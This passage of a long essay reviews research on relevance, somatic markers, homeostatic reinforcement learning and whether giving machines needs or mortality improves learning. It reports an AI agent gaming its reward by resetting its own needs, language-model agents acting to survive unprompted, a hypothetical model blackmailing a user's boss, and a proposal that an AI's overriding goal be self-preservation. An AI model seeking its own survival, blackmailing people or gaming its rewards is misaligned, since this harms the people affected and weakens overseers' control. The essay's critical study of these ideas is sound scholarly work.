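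In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including John Vervaeke, make a stronger claim. They hold that every algorithm is confined to a "small world", in which someone has already defined the objects, rules and problems, while organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous cues. A rule of thumb can shorten a search, but only after someone has recognised what kind of problem it is. Looking for the right way to frame the problem is itself a search, which needs its own frame, and so on without end. Organisms escape this regress, they argue, because a living thing has to keep producing itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it before it calculates anything. Jaeger had already concluded in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), which compares living systems with algorithms, that an algorithm never faces the problem of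 relevance.

The regress is a serious difficulty for a machine that has to reason its way to every judgement of relevance, but much less serious for one that gets those judgements in some other way. A young rabbit attends to a shadow overhead without deducing that it should, because natural selection built that response into rabbits, and the regress stops there. Training can also stop the regress, by adjusting a network until it responds to useful features, without anyone writing down what makes them useful.

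Jaeger and colleagues reply that training still takes place inside a frame that a programmer supplied, even when nobody labels the data. But for a language model, that frame is little more than a list of word fragments and the task of predicting the next one, and models trained this way answer questions that no programmer foresaw. Jaeger and colleagues also allow that algorithms can imitate relevance realization, and deny only that they can capture all of it. Organisms don't notice everything relevant in a large world either. Comparing machines with people therefore requires an estimate of how much more the machines miss, which an argument from incompleteness doesn't provide.

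Not everyone who uses the theory ties it to life, either. Jaeger and colleagues complain that the 2012 account is still computational, since it takes an agent's goals for granted and describes how the agent divides its effort among them. *Realize What Matters* (2026) also treats the theory computationally, turning it into principles for organising very large amounts of text. It keeps the ideas that relevance depends on the task and emerges through continued interaction, and a machine can be assigned a task and keep interacting.

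Heylighen's version of the claim starts from evolution. He borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", a mechanism inside an animal that rejects a bad action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Later selectors work further ahead, so an animal that has learned to recognise a thornbush can avoid it without first feeling the thorns. Each selector deals with its own part of the situation, and the animal never adds them up into a single score. Such values serve as "relevance filters", because an animal's senses pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the rest.

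This is a convincing account of where animal attention came from. It leaves open whether people still depend on bodily feelings to filter their options when they choose a job or sort their papers.

### Damasio's patient Elliot

In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could no longer keep a job. When sorting documents, he might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to arrange them by date, size or relevance to the case. He lost his savings in bad business ventures, and he described what had happened to him without distress.

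Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, reports the same pattern in other patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their language, logic, attention and factual knowledge were normal, but their emotions were weak and their personal decisions were disastrous. His somatic marker hypothesis proposed a single cause for both deficits. It holds that this part of the brain learns to link kinds of situations with the bodily states that accompanied them. When a similar situation recurs, the brain reactivates the bodily state, which marks an option as good or bad, sometimes without the person noticing. The person can then drop many options immediately and reason about the few that remain. Without markers, Damasio wrote, the options become "virtually equalized", and the person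 has to work through them by logic alone. Elliot's afternoon with the documents looks like a small case of the frame problem.

Even if Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is right, it doesn't require a living body. Damasio distinguished a "body loop", in which the body really changes, from an "as if body loop", in which the brain produces the corresponding pattern without involving the body. He thought people might now use the second more often than the first. A marker of that second kind is a learned evaluation attached to an option, and a computer can store one.

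Elliot's needs were also intact. He still had to eat and pay for somewhere to live, and he suffered losses when he chose badly. Despite these stakes, he could not tell what mattered, so having needs is not sufficient for a sense of relevance. His case provides no evidence about whether needs are necessary, because he had all the usual ones.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa wanted a laboratory test to detect the problem. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The winnings and penalties for the first ten cards of each deck are as follows.

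| Deck | Gain on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | Loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | Gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gain of $250 |

The group compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway. The patients kept drawing mainly from A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. In a further experiment, the researchers tracked tiny changes in sweating by measuring the skin's electrical conductance. Healthy players began to show a response in the seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The patients showed no such response beforehand, although they reacted normally when they lost money.

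In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group then made the bolder claim that unconscious signals steer healthy players towards the good decks before the players know which decks are good. The experimenters paused the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, and asked players to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

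Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such vague questions had missed much of what the players knew. They gave 20 students the same game with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Another 20 students got the original questions. Because decks A and B are ahead early in the game, Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it matched what that player had seen so far. At every check, including the first, most of the students who filled in the questionnaire could identify one of the two best decks. They identified the best decks more reliably than they chose them, and almost everyone who chose well could report knowledge that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious markers were not needed to explain the players' behaviour.

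Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, answered that this experiment included no patients and no skin measurements. They also welcomed the finding that players know more than they act on, because they think emotion connects knowing with doing. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it changes emotion's role from finding out what matters to acting on it.

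Later experiments have mostly gone against the 1997 claim. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded players' skin responses and knowledge. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before then their anticipatory skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a game whose payoffs changed over time and found no support for the hypothesis in several tests. Critics have also questioned what is wrong with the patients, as Stocco and Fum (2007) mention. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2005 that such patients played normally when the cards were reordered so that the bad decks no longer looked best at the start. The patients may therefore have trouble giving up a first impression.

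Healthy players also choose less well than either side assumed. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that students asked the original questions took 27 of their 100 cards from deck B, and those given the detailed questionnaire took about 22. Both groups took about 14 from deck A. The two decks lose the same amount on average, but B wins nine times out of ten. The students had not learned to avoid B through either gut feeling or conscious knowledge.

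Damasio's hypothesis is still disputed. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* summarises replies from its defenders, who regard none of the criticisms as fatal and cite brain-imaging and drug studies as well as the card game. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the hypothesis and notes that, in Damasio's own sequence, the bodily response comes after the brain has evaluated the stimulus. If so, the evaluation cannot begin in the body. There is good evidence that ventromedial damage can ruin everyday decisions while leaving measured intelligence intact, but only weak evidence that bodily signals guide healthy people before they know what they are doing.

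None of these experiments tested needs. The money was not real, and Maia and McClelland's students got course credit for taking part. The players tried to win because an experimenter had told them to win as much as they could, and most of them worked out which decks were best for that.

### What language models take from human writing

Asked why a cake sank in the middle, a language model will probably mention the oven temperature and the baking powder, but not the colour of the kitchen walls. It has no need for cake, and a wrong answer has no consequences for it. Heylighen accepts that language models have no needs yet focus on what is relevant, and he offers an explanation.

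Heylighen shows that a language model can't choose a reply by comparing every possible one, because a 500-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 different forms. Instead, the model scores the possible next words, picks a likely one and repeats, which takes about five million scores for 500 words. The scores are useful only if they reflect what matters. Heylighen thinks they do, because the training text came from people who had already chosen what to mention. Cooks write about oven temperature because it affects the cake, and people care about cake because they eat. A mechanism called attention also lets the model give more weight to the earlier words in a conversation that are most relevant to what comes next, and human ratings during training reinforce the replies that people find helpful.

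On Heylighen's account, the model has "acquired preferences" rather than values of its own. His account still contradicts the strong claim that only a system with needs can tell what is relevant. It is compatible with the weaker claim that a sense of relevance must originally come from living things, even if a machine can then learn it from them.

Ma and Narayanan disagree with part of this explanation. They argue that a purely predictive model learns which symbols go together but cannot rank one state of affairs above another until something outside the text, such as human ratings, supplies the ranking. Heylighen thinks much of the ranking is already in the text. In either case, the learner can get the ranking without having a metabolism.

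Jaeger and colleagues could object that the model has learned what is relevant to people and that nothing is relevant to the model itself. That may well be true, but someone who asks why their cake sank only needs the model to identify what is relevant to bakers.

### Heylighen's objection to the orthogonality thesis

Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, does not apply to language models because they learn knowledge and values together, from the same sentences. Given "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly complete it with something like "morally wrong", since that is how people write. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

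He adds that a machine built to maximise one quantity and ignore everything else would lose its filters and face the frame problem again. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of things, such as rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, along with the side effects of each remedy.

His point about learning is plausible as a description of how models behave by default, but it may still be possible to separate the values and knowledge that a model learned together. A fraud investigator and a fraudster need to notice many of the same things about a set of accounts, but they use them for opposite ends. Heylighen's own safety advice assumes that a model can likewise have the knowledge without using it well. He warns that users will ask for bomb instructions, and that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the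 user's boss, so he wants developers to train models to refuse such things. That extra training would be unnecessary if good values always came with the knowledge. And if training can improve a model's values while leaving its knowledge in place, other training could presumably make its values worse.

Heylighen's argument about maximisers would also rule out AlphaZero, which maximises a single number and copes with the many possible moves because it has learned which ones tend to lead to that number. Heylighen could answer that a chessboard is a closed world. But a machine with a strange goal in the open world could use the same sense of relevance that other models learn from human writing. Like a human factory manager, it would need a good idea of the likely obstacles, not a complete list. Heylighen gives a good reason to expect language models to have fairly conventional values unless someone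 changes them, but this does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

### Where the human record gives no guidance

A sense of relevance learned from human writing should be least reliable where people have written nothing useful. Heylighen expects this to limit AI. He argues that models have already absorbed most of what people have recorded, and that gathering new knowledge means going out into the world with hypotheses, experience and "inherent value systems". He accepts that neural networks can find patterns people have missed if the data are good, for example in the molecular causes of cancer, and that AI has recently had impressive results in settling mathematical conjectures. He cites two 2026 case studies by Kirgis and colleagues as evidence of a limit. In these studies, AI agents did much worse than people on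 open-ended research questions despite having plenty of computing power.

A machine can sometimes do without a human record. AlphaZero learned without human games because each game it played ended in a clear result. In mathematics, a program that can check its proofs gets similar feedback. A machine can therefore learn what is relevant from its own needs, from human writing, or from repeated trials with a dependable result. The hard cases are those where neither human writing nor such trials are available. For example, a laboratory with a new instrument might have forty anomalous measurements and enough money to follow up only one, and it might take five years to learn whether it chose well.

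It is hard to see how needs would help the laboratory. In 1964 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not get rid of a faint hiss in their antenna, and they suspected, among other things, the droppings of pigeons that had nested in it. The hiss turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. Penzias and Wilson had all the ordinary human needs, but they recognized that the noise was important only through a theory that other physicists were working on. A scientist's feeling for what is important or beautiful may have grown out of much older instincts, as Heylighen could say, but scientists also write about importance and beauty, so a model can learn from that writing too.

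Scientists also have years of experience watching their own projects fail, which current models mostly lack. Published papers report far more successes than dead ends. If AI agents choose poor research questions, it might be because they have no needs, or because they have had little practice choosing questions and seeing the results. The case studies Heylighen cites cannot separate these explanations.

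A better test would use a model trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers would give it raw data from a field that opened up after that date and ask it to rank the questions worth pursuing. People who did not know the field would rank them from the same data, and researchers would compare both rankings with the questions that turned out to matter. If the model kept favouring questions that resembled old successes and missed the important ones, while the people did not, the model's borrowed sense of relevance would have failed the test.

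To attribute that failure to the absence of needs, the researchers would first have to let the model practise on many such fields, with the outcomes as feedback, and see whether the gap closed. If the gap remained, they could give one of two identical copies of the model an energy budget to maintain, as Li did with a small model, and test whether that copy became better at picking the questions that mattered.

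## Machines built with something to lose, and whether they learn better

Researchers have built small machines that must keep some internal variable within bounds, and have sometimes compared them with machines that have no such requirement. If needs help a machine learn, the machines with the requirement should learn better in these comparisons.

### From Ashby's homeostat to vulnerable robots

In the late 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat from four electrical units, each with a needle whose position affected the other three. When a needle moved outside a safe range, a switch in its unit jumped at random among 25 settings until the needle came back. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and the machine could usually find one that worked, even after Ashby reversed a connection or joined two needles with a rod. The homeostat regulated itself, but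 a needle that stayed out of range did it no harm.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines that would suffer harm if they failed to regulate themselves. Damasio's earlier somatic marker hypothesis gave bodily signals a role in human decisions. Man and Damasio write that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open the question "whose goals?" They answer that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overriding goal of its own, self-preservation.

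Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot has no reason to monitor its own condition if its owners keep it charged, wired up and at a comfortable temperature. Man and Damasio would therefore build robots from soft materials with embedded sensors. A cut in the skin could then threaten what lay underneath, and the robot could detect the cut and start a repair. Neural networks would learn how events outside the robot affect its internal state. Man and Damasio suspect that such a robot "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters" without a programmer foreseeing each one.

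They offered this as a design and a prediction, and had no such robot to test. Their main reason for believing the prediction is that advanced thinking evolved from older mechanisms for keeping the body alive. That may be correct as history, but a capacity can later be used independently of its original function. For example, primate hands evolved for gripping branches, but people can learn the piano without climbing trees.

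### Reward as relief from a need

A vulnerable robot would need a way to turn the state of its body into a signal it could learn from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already proposed one to explain how animals learn. In their model, an outcome earns a reward if it brings the body closer to its ideal state, whereas in most reinforcement learning a designer decides what earns a reward.

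Every variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a current value h and an ideal value s, called the set point. The drive D measures how far the body as a whole is from its set points:

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance. The reward r for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

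With one variable, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 and has fallen to 4, so its drive is 6² = 36. A meal that adds 3 units raises its energy to 7, where the drive is 3² = 9, so the reward is 27. If the animal eats the same meal at 8, its energy rises to 11, the drive falls from 4 to 1, and the reward is 3. At 9, the meal takes its energy past the set point to 12, the drive rises from 1 to 4, and the reward is −3. So the formula makes food rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one, without anyone having to specify a reward for food.

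Since each reward is the difference between two drives, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that starves from 8 down to 1 and then eats its way back to 8 loses 77 and regains 77, for a total of zero. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this result by discounting later rewards, which means counting them for less. If each step's delay takes off a tenth, the recovery is worth only 69.3 and the total is -7.7. They prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted deviations from the set point smallest.

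The theory also accounts for foresight. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature, but when experimenters gave a distinctive cue before each daily injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response from reductions in drive alone.

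One objection is that a single total can hide a fatal shortage. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, imagine an animal overheating and suffocating in a burning building, with each need at 8 out of 10. If it tracked only the total, it could halve its need by getting away from the flames, and then suffocate. With squared distances, its drive would fall from 128 to 64, and the animal would get a large reward while still suffocating. Solms and colleagues accept that an agent must compare its options on one scale, but they want it to score them using a model that keeps the needs separate. Keramati and Gutkin's formula could also come closer to this with a much larger exponent n, which would let the worst shortage dominate the total.

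These equations don't require the learner to be in danger. Suppose one program would lose its memory at zero energy and another would carry on as before. As with the two copies of the agent that paid its own server bills, both programs will learn the same things from the same observations and rewards, as long as neither reaches zero.

### The digit classifier that adjusted its own learning rate

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to put a machine's ability to learn at risk. They used a small neural network that identified handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images. The network corrects its weights after each example, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the corrections. If the rate is too low, the network adapts too slowly when conditions change, while a rate that is too high lets each new example overwrite too much of what the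 network has learned.

Man and colleagues let the digits act on the network's learning rate like food or drugs. The rate started at 0.005. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered it by 0.0005, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it by the same amount. At regular intervals, for example after every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. To decide, it trained two temporary copies of itself on the last 100 images, one at the current rate and the other at the rate that ingesting the digit would produce. It ingested the digit only if the copy with the altered rate classified those images more accurately.

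The experimenters changed the network's environment by swapping labels. After a swap of 0 and 9, every image of a zero was labeled "nine" and every image of a nine was labeled "zero", which also reversed the effects of the two images on the learning rate. The number of swaps ranged from none to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500, a swap occurred every 100 images.

There were two control networks, one with a constant learning rate and one with a rate that drifted at random. The results average 20 runs of each kind of network. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the homeostatic network did only slightly worse up to about 10 swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network fell almost to the 10 per cent accuracy expected by chance with ten digits, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The random-rate network was erratic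 throughout. The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

In a further experiment, Man and colleagues alternated periods of frequent swaps with calmer ones. The homeostatic network raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent and had the best average accuracy over the whole cycle. It lowered the rate much more slowly, so it could do relatively badly once swaps became less frequent.

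Man and colleagues read these results as showing the advantage of having one's own "skin in the game". The gain at high rates of change is large, but it is doubtful that vulnerability caused it. In the published pseudocode, the network's classification of a digit determines only whether it tries a higher or a lower rate. The network then keeps or discards the change according to the test on the two copies. If it misclassifies a 9 as a 0, it tries a lower rate when it should have tried a higher one, and discards the lower rate if it doesn't help. The network misses one chance to improve its rate, but the mistake doesn't harm it the way mistaking a toadstool for a mushroom might harm a person.

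A network could therefore toss a coin, instead of using the digit, to choose between a higher and a lower learning rate, and then run the same test on two copies. It would have nothing at stake in what it classified and would probably adapt about as well. The wandering-rate control does not settle this because it leaves out both the digits and the test. Another useful control would be a constant rate set at the higher level that the homeostatic network reached under 500 swaps, since the starting rate of 0.005 may have been too low for such a changeable environment. The homeostatic network also got more training, because with a decision every 100 images, its copies did two rounds for each round that the other networks did.

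Man and colleagues also did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that automatically adjusts the size of each weight's corrections. They argue that Adam relies on a running record of past corrections, which goes out of date when the labels change. This might well make Adam perform worse, but only a test would show by how much.

A learner can also raise its learning rate in response to trouble without having any needs. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, defines "stress" as a running average of how far results have fallen short of what the program expected, and computes the learning rate as

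base rate × (1 + λ × tanh(stress))

The function tanh levels off at 1, so the rate can never exceed (1 + λ) times its base value. In one of Tiwari's tests, a program spends 500 episodes learning to balance a pole, and then gravity roughly triples without warning. The program's errors grow, its stress rises and it starts to make larger corrections. Tiwari calls this homeostatic regulation, but the program does not break if its stress stays high. Such a rule may or may not beat a well-tuned ordinary learner, but the result would not depend on whether the program has anything to lose.

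### Agents with artificial needs in 2025 and 2026

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward of Keramati and Gutkin's kind against several controls. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. Each had three "needs" that grew at every step: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. An agent earned one reward for reaching the goal and another for the fall in its squared drive. When the needs grew slowly, the agents mastered the task in all 20 training runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents rewarded only for reaching the goal.

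This is weak evidence for needs, because hints in the rewards explain most of the benefit. An agent rewarded for picking things up and opening doors has a strong hint about how to get through a locked door. To check for this, Metoyer trained agents whose needs did not return once met. They first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs kept returning. Metoyer had predicted that returning needs would create urgency and speed up learning, but the prediction failed all four tests. The need for new views, tested alone, also did worse than an ordinary curiosity bonus, which led to success in 17 of 20 runs, compared with at most 11 for the need.

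Fast-growing needs hurt the agents in this task. Most agents with such needs got into the habit of dropping the key and picking it up again, which kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum. In a second task, with a key and a locked door in a corridor, agents gave up this habit early, and all of them succeeded, with or without needs.

Metoyer also gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. With this action, agents mastered the key-and-door task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Completing the task would still have earned them more than resetting their needs alone. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and an agent could collect no more relief than that in one episode. An agent that reset its needs once or twice and then reached the goal would have earned at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked.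 But the agents could get more than nine tenths of the available relief while moving almost at random, and nearly all failed to learn the rest of the task.

A penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough to restore success in all 20 runs. This fits Spivak's point that a distress signal must be hard to silence. The designer of a hungry machine has to build in that difficulty, and a clever machine would have more ways around it than an agent in a grid.

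Metoyer's agents had drives but no survival stake. An agent whose three needs stayed at their maximum for a whole episode could still see and move as well as before. Solms and colleagues' agent has to meet three competing needs in a simple virtual world to stay "alive", and a wrong inference about how to meet a need can take it towards "its own oblivion". They wanted to know whether such an agent might have feelings. Many scientists take it as a sign of feeling when animals return to places where they have had drugs such as cocaine, which have no nutritional value. Solms and colleagues discuss how their agent can show a similar preference, but they do not compare its learning with that of an agent that cannot die.

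Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a simulated agent with a body that wears out. The agent learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it, and it chooses its words by estimating how the partner's response will affect the rest of its life. When bodily damage lasted, the agent's choice of words altered its own future. When the experimenters reset the body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected its survival. The comparison shows that lasting damage can tie speech to survival, though this nearly follows from what "lasting" means. It does not settle whether that tie makes the agent better at learning to speak.

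Language-model agents are awkward subjects for this research because they already act to survive before they have anything to lose, which makes it hard to tell what adding a real stake contributes. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put several models into a simulation where they had to find energy. All of them acted to survive although nobody had told them to, and some gave up resources for the good of the group. The paper attributes this to the models' training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

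In *The Energy Society* (2026), each fragment of text that an agent produces uses up some of the energy that keeps it running. The larger models tended to run down fastest, even when the experimenters removed an extra energy penalty for size, and the prospect of running out did not make them concise. An agent that used energy quickly could still survive by choosing valuable jobs and solving them reliably. Li, who put a small language model on an energy budget, hypothesizes that vulnerability can bring about agency.

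### Whether mortality would make a machine generalize

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, make the most detailed case that machines with something to lose would learn better, in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They think current AI systems are bad at generalizing, which means coping with circumstances unlike those in which they learned, partly because these systems have nothing to lose.

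Christov-Moore and colleagues start from two conditions that every organism faces. An organism is part of the world it acts on, so events can change its senses, its limbs and the way it makes decisions. It also drifts towards death unless it acts. They describe death as a terminal state, from which an agent can reach no other state whatever it does. This state allows no restart, unlike the terminal states in many simulations, which only end the episode and let the program start again with everything it has learned.

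Death is the extreme case of irreversibility, which they measure by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is much harder to undo than taking off its lid. In a world with many irreversible changes, an agent's past limits what it can do next, and a bad decision can leave it with few options long before it dies. They argue that an agent has to keep its options open to survive for a long time.

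They measure options by empowerment, a quantity that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Polani is also a member of Christov-Moore's group. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions can carry about the state it will be in afterwards. If A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows,

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

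Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about.

An agent in the middle of an empty grid can step north, south, east or west. Its four actions lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and about 1.58 bits of empowerment. At the bottom of a pit it can't climb out of, all four actions have the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Its empowerment is also 0 if the floor is so slippery that every attempted step lands on a random neighbouring square,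 because the agent has no influence over which of the four outcomes occurs.

The measure also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With three steps in the open, it can finish on any of 16 squares, so its empowerment is 4 bits. If there is a pit directly to its east, it can no longer reach the square three steps east, because the only three-step route goes through the pit. It can still reach the other 15 squares, including the pit itself, since the formula counts falling in as something the agent can do. Its empowerment therefore falls only to about 3.9 bits. An agent that seeks high empowerment will not step into the pit, where it would have none, but it has little reason to avoid standing at the edge. If the ground might crumble, the agent needs a good model of that risk as well as a preference for high empowerment.

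Christov-Moore and colleagues think mortality would push an agent to acquire such models. To keep its options open for years, it would have to understand what causes what, including how its own sensors and motors work and when they might fail. Causal knowledge transfers to new situations better than memorised responses do. For example, someone who knows that wet leaves are slippery can apply this to a road they have never seen, where having memorised the bends in another road would not help.

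The link between causal knowledge and generalization is plausible, but mortality is only one possible reason to acquire causal knowledge. A designer could instead reward a program for predicting the results of its actions in thousands of different worlds, and give it a new body in each. A program can also calculate empowerment from its model of the world, whether or not its hardware is in danger. And survival does not always require much understanding, since grass has lasted for tens of millions of years by growing back after animals eat it.

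Mortality could even get in the way of learning, because an agent that dies from a mistake can't learn from it. AlphaZero learned from every one of the many games it lost in training, which would have been impossible if its first loss had erased it. Christov-Moore and colleagues can answer that an organism doesn't have to die to learn about danger. On their account, it predicts how likely it is to stay intact, feels better or worse as the prediction changes, and uses persistent stress as a sign that it must revise its model or its behaviour. This is a good answer, but it means that the organism learns from the warning signal, and a designer can give the same signal to an agent that restarts after every accident.

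They also expect an agent that has directly experienced irreversible loss to become cautious about drastic actions, and they think this would make it safer. But caution limits learning, because an agent that avoids every action it cannot undo will never find out what most of those actions do.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that an agent can adapt dramatically only if the world can change how it senses, moves and decides, and that anything open to such change is also open to damage. They regard this trade-off as fundamental. It probably is for animals, but a program can save a copy of itself before trying something risky. Man and colleagues' digit classifier did this each time it evaluated a new learning rate, and discarded the copies afterwards.

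*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* reports no experiments, and the studies it cites as support address narrower questions. In one, simulated agents that tried to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible went straight to food when their energy was low and wandered freely when it was high. They did this without any reward for surviving, but the result concerns motivation rather than transfer to unfamiliar circumstances. In another, agents that used their bodily state to switch between behaviours did better than agents with other designs, especially in more complex environments. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes a related design in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the next action. Comparing such designs can show which way of handling needs works best, but not whether agents with needs do better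 than agents without them.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that shared vulnerability will lead machines to care for others, but an experiment they cite points to a limit. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man paired two agents that each had to regulate its body to survive. An agent in poor condition was less able to look after itself, a vulnerability the paper describes as circular. Agents that could see their partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the designers made the partner's distance from its set point part of the agent's own drive. Being mortal and seeing another agent in trouble did not make these agents care, so the designers had to add care as they might add any other goal.

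### What "AGI Needs Hunger" would predict

*AGI Needs Hunger* goes further than Christov-Moore and colleagues in describing what present AI lacks. It describes current systems as good at pattern recognition, reasoning and planning but "fundamentally unmotivated", because they pursue objectives set from outside and have no internal pressure to persist or adapt. It attributes this to the absence of metabolic scarcity and predicts that artificial hunger will produce real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness.

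The paper presents this as a position with falsifiable predictions, but the three results it expects (consciousness, "real" agency and self-directed learning) need very different tests. A machine's performance cannot settle whether it is conscious, and "real" agency may just mean having needs, in which case giving a machine needs would produce it by definition. Self-directed learning is the easiest to test. If present systems lack it because they face no scarcity, then a system with more data, memory and computing power should still sit idle whenever nobody gives it a task. A system that had to earn its energy should look for things to learn, and its curiosity should fade if someone gave it unlimited energy.

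Animals do not fit the last of these predictions very well. When biologists gave wild meerkats extra food, the young ones played more. A hungry animal tends to concentrate on food, and much of what looks like learning for its own sake happens when the animal is full and safe. A defender can reasonably reply that a well-fed meerkat could still starve, and that its nervous system evolved under scarcity. But in that case the important pressure comes from the history of the species rather than the individual's hunger, and a machine might get the benefit from a training process that selected for curiosity, without ever going hungry.

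An experiment could test hunger itself by using three versions of one agent, each with the same total computing power. The hungry version would have an energy store that ran down as it worked, and its memory would shrink as the store emptied. The sheltered version would see the same kind of energy gauge and get the same rewards for refilling it, but an empty store would not affect its memory. The third version would have no gauge. After training, all three would go into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the experimenters would measure how much each learned.

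If both versions with a gauge did better than the one without, Metoyer's result suggests checking whether refilling the store had taught them skills that the new environments happened to reward. If only the hungry version did better, that would be the first good reason to think that the danger itself improves learning. The hungry version would have a handicap, because whenever its energy ran low it would have less memory to help it find more energy.

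## Goals set by numbers, words or curiosity instead of appetites

The sheltered agent in that comparison would lose nothing if its gauge ran down, but it would still work to refill it because its designers rewarded it for doing so. Most goals that machines have today also come from designers or users, and involve no hunger or danger. An engineer can write a goal as a number to maximise, a user can type one as a sentence, and training can produce one as a habit.

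### How a goal works without an appetite

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. A planning program then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose such a program has to send a van by one of two roads. The motorway takes 30 minutes nine times out of ten and 90 minutes when there is an accident, while the back road always takes 40. If the utility of a trip is minus its length in minutes, the motorway scores −(0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90) = −36 and the back road scores −40, so the program picks the motorway. If the designer changes only the utility, to 1 for arriving within an hour and 0 for arriving later, the motorway scores 0.9 and the back road scores 1, so the program picks the back road.

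A program that doesn't know such probabilities can learn from rewards instead. Imagine one that presses either a left or a right button, and starts by pressing each half the time. The right button returns a reward of 1 and the left button returns 0. After each press, the program adjusts the probability p of the button it has just pressed:

new p = p + 0.1 × reward × (1 − p)

The first press of the right button raises the program's probability of choosing it again from 0.5 to 0.55, and the second raises it to 0.595. Pressing the left button changes nothing, because the reward is 0. After 20 rewarded presses, the program chooses the right button about 94 per cent of the time.

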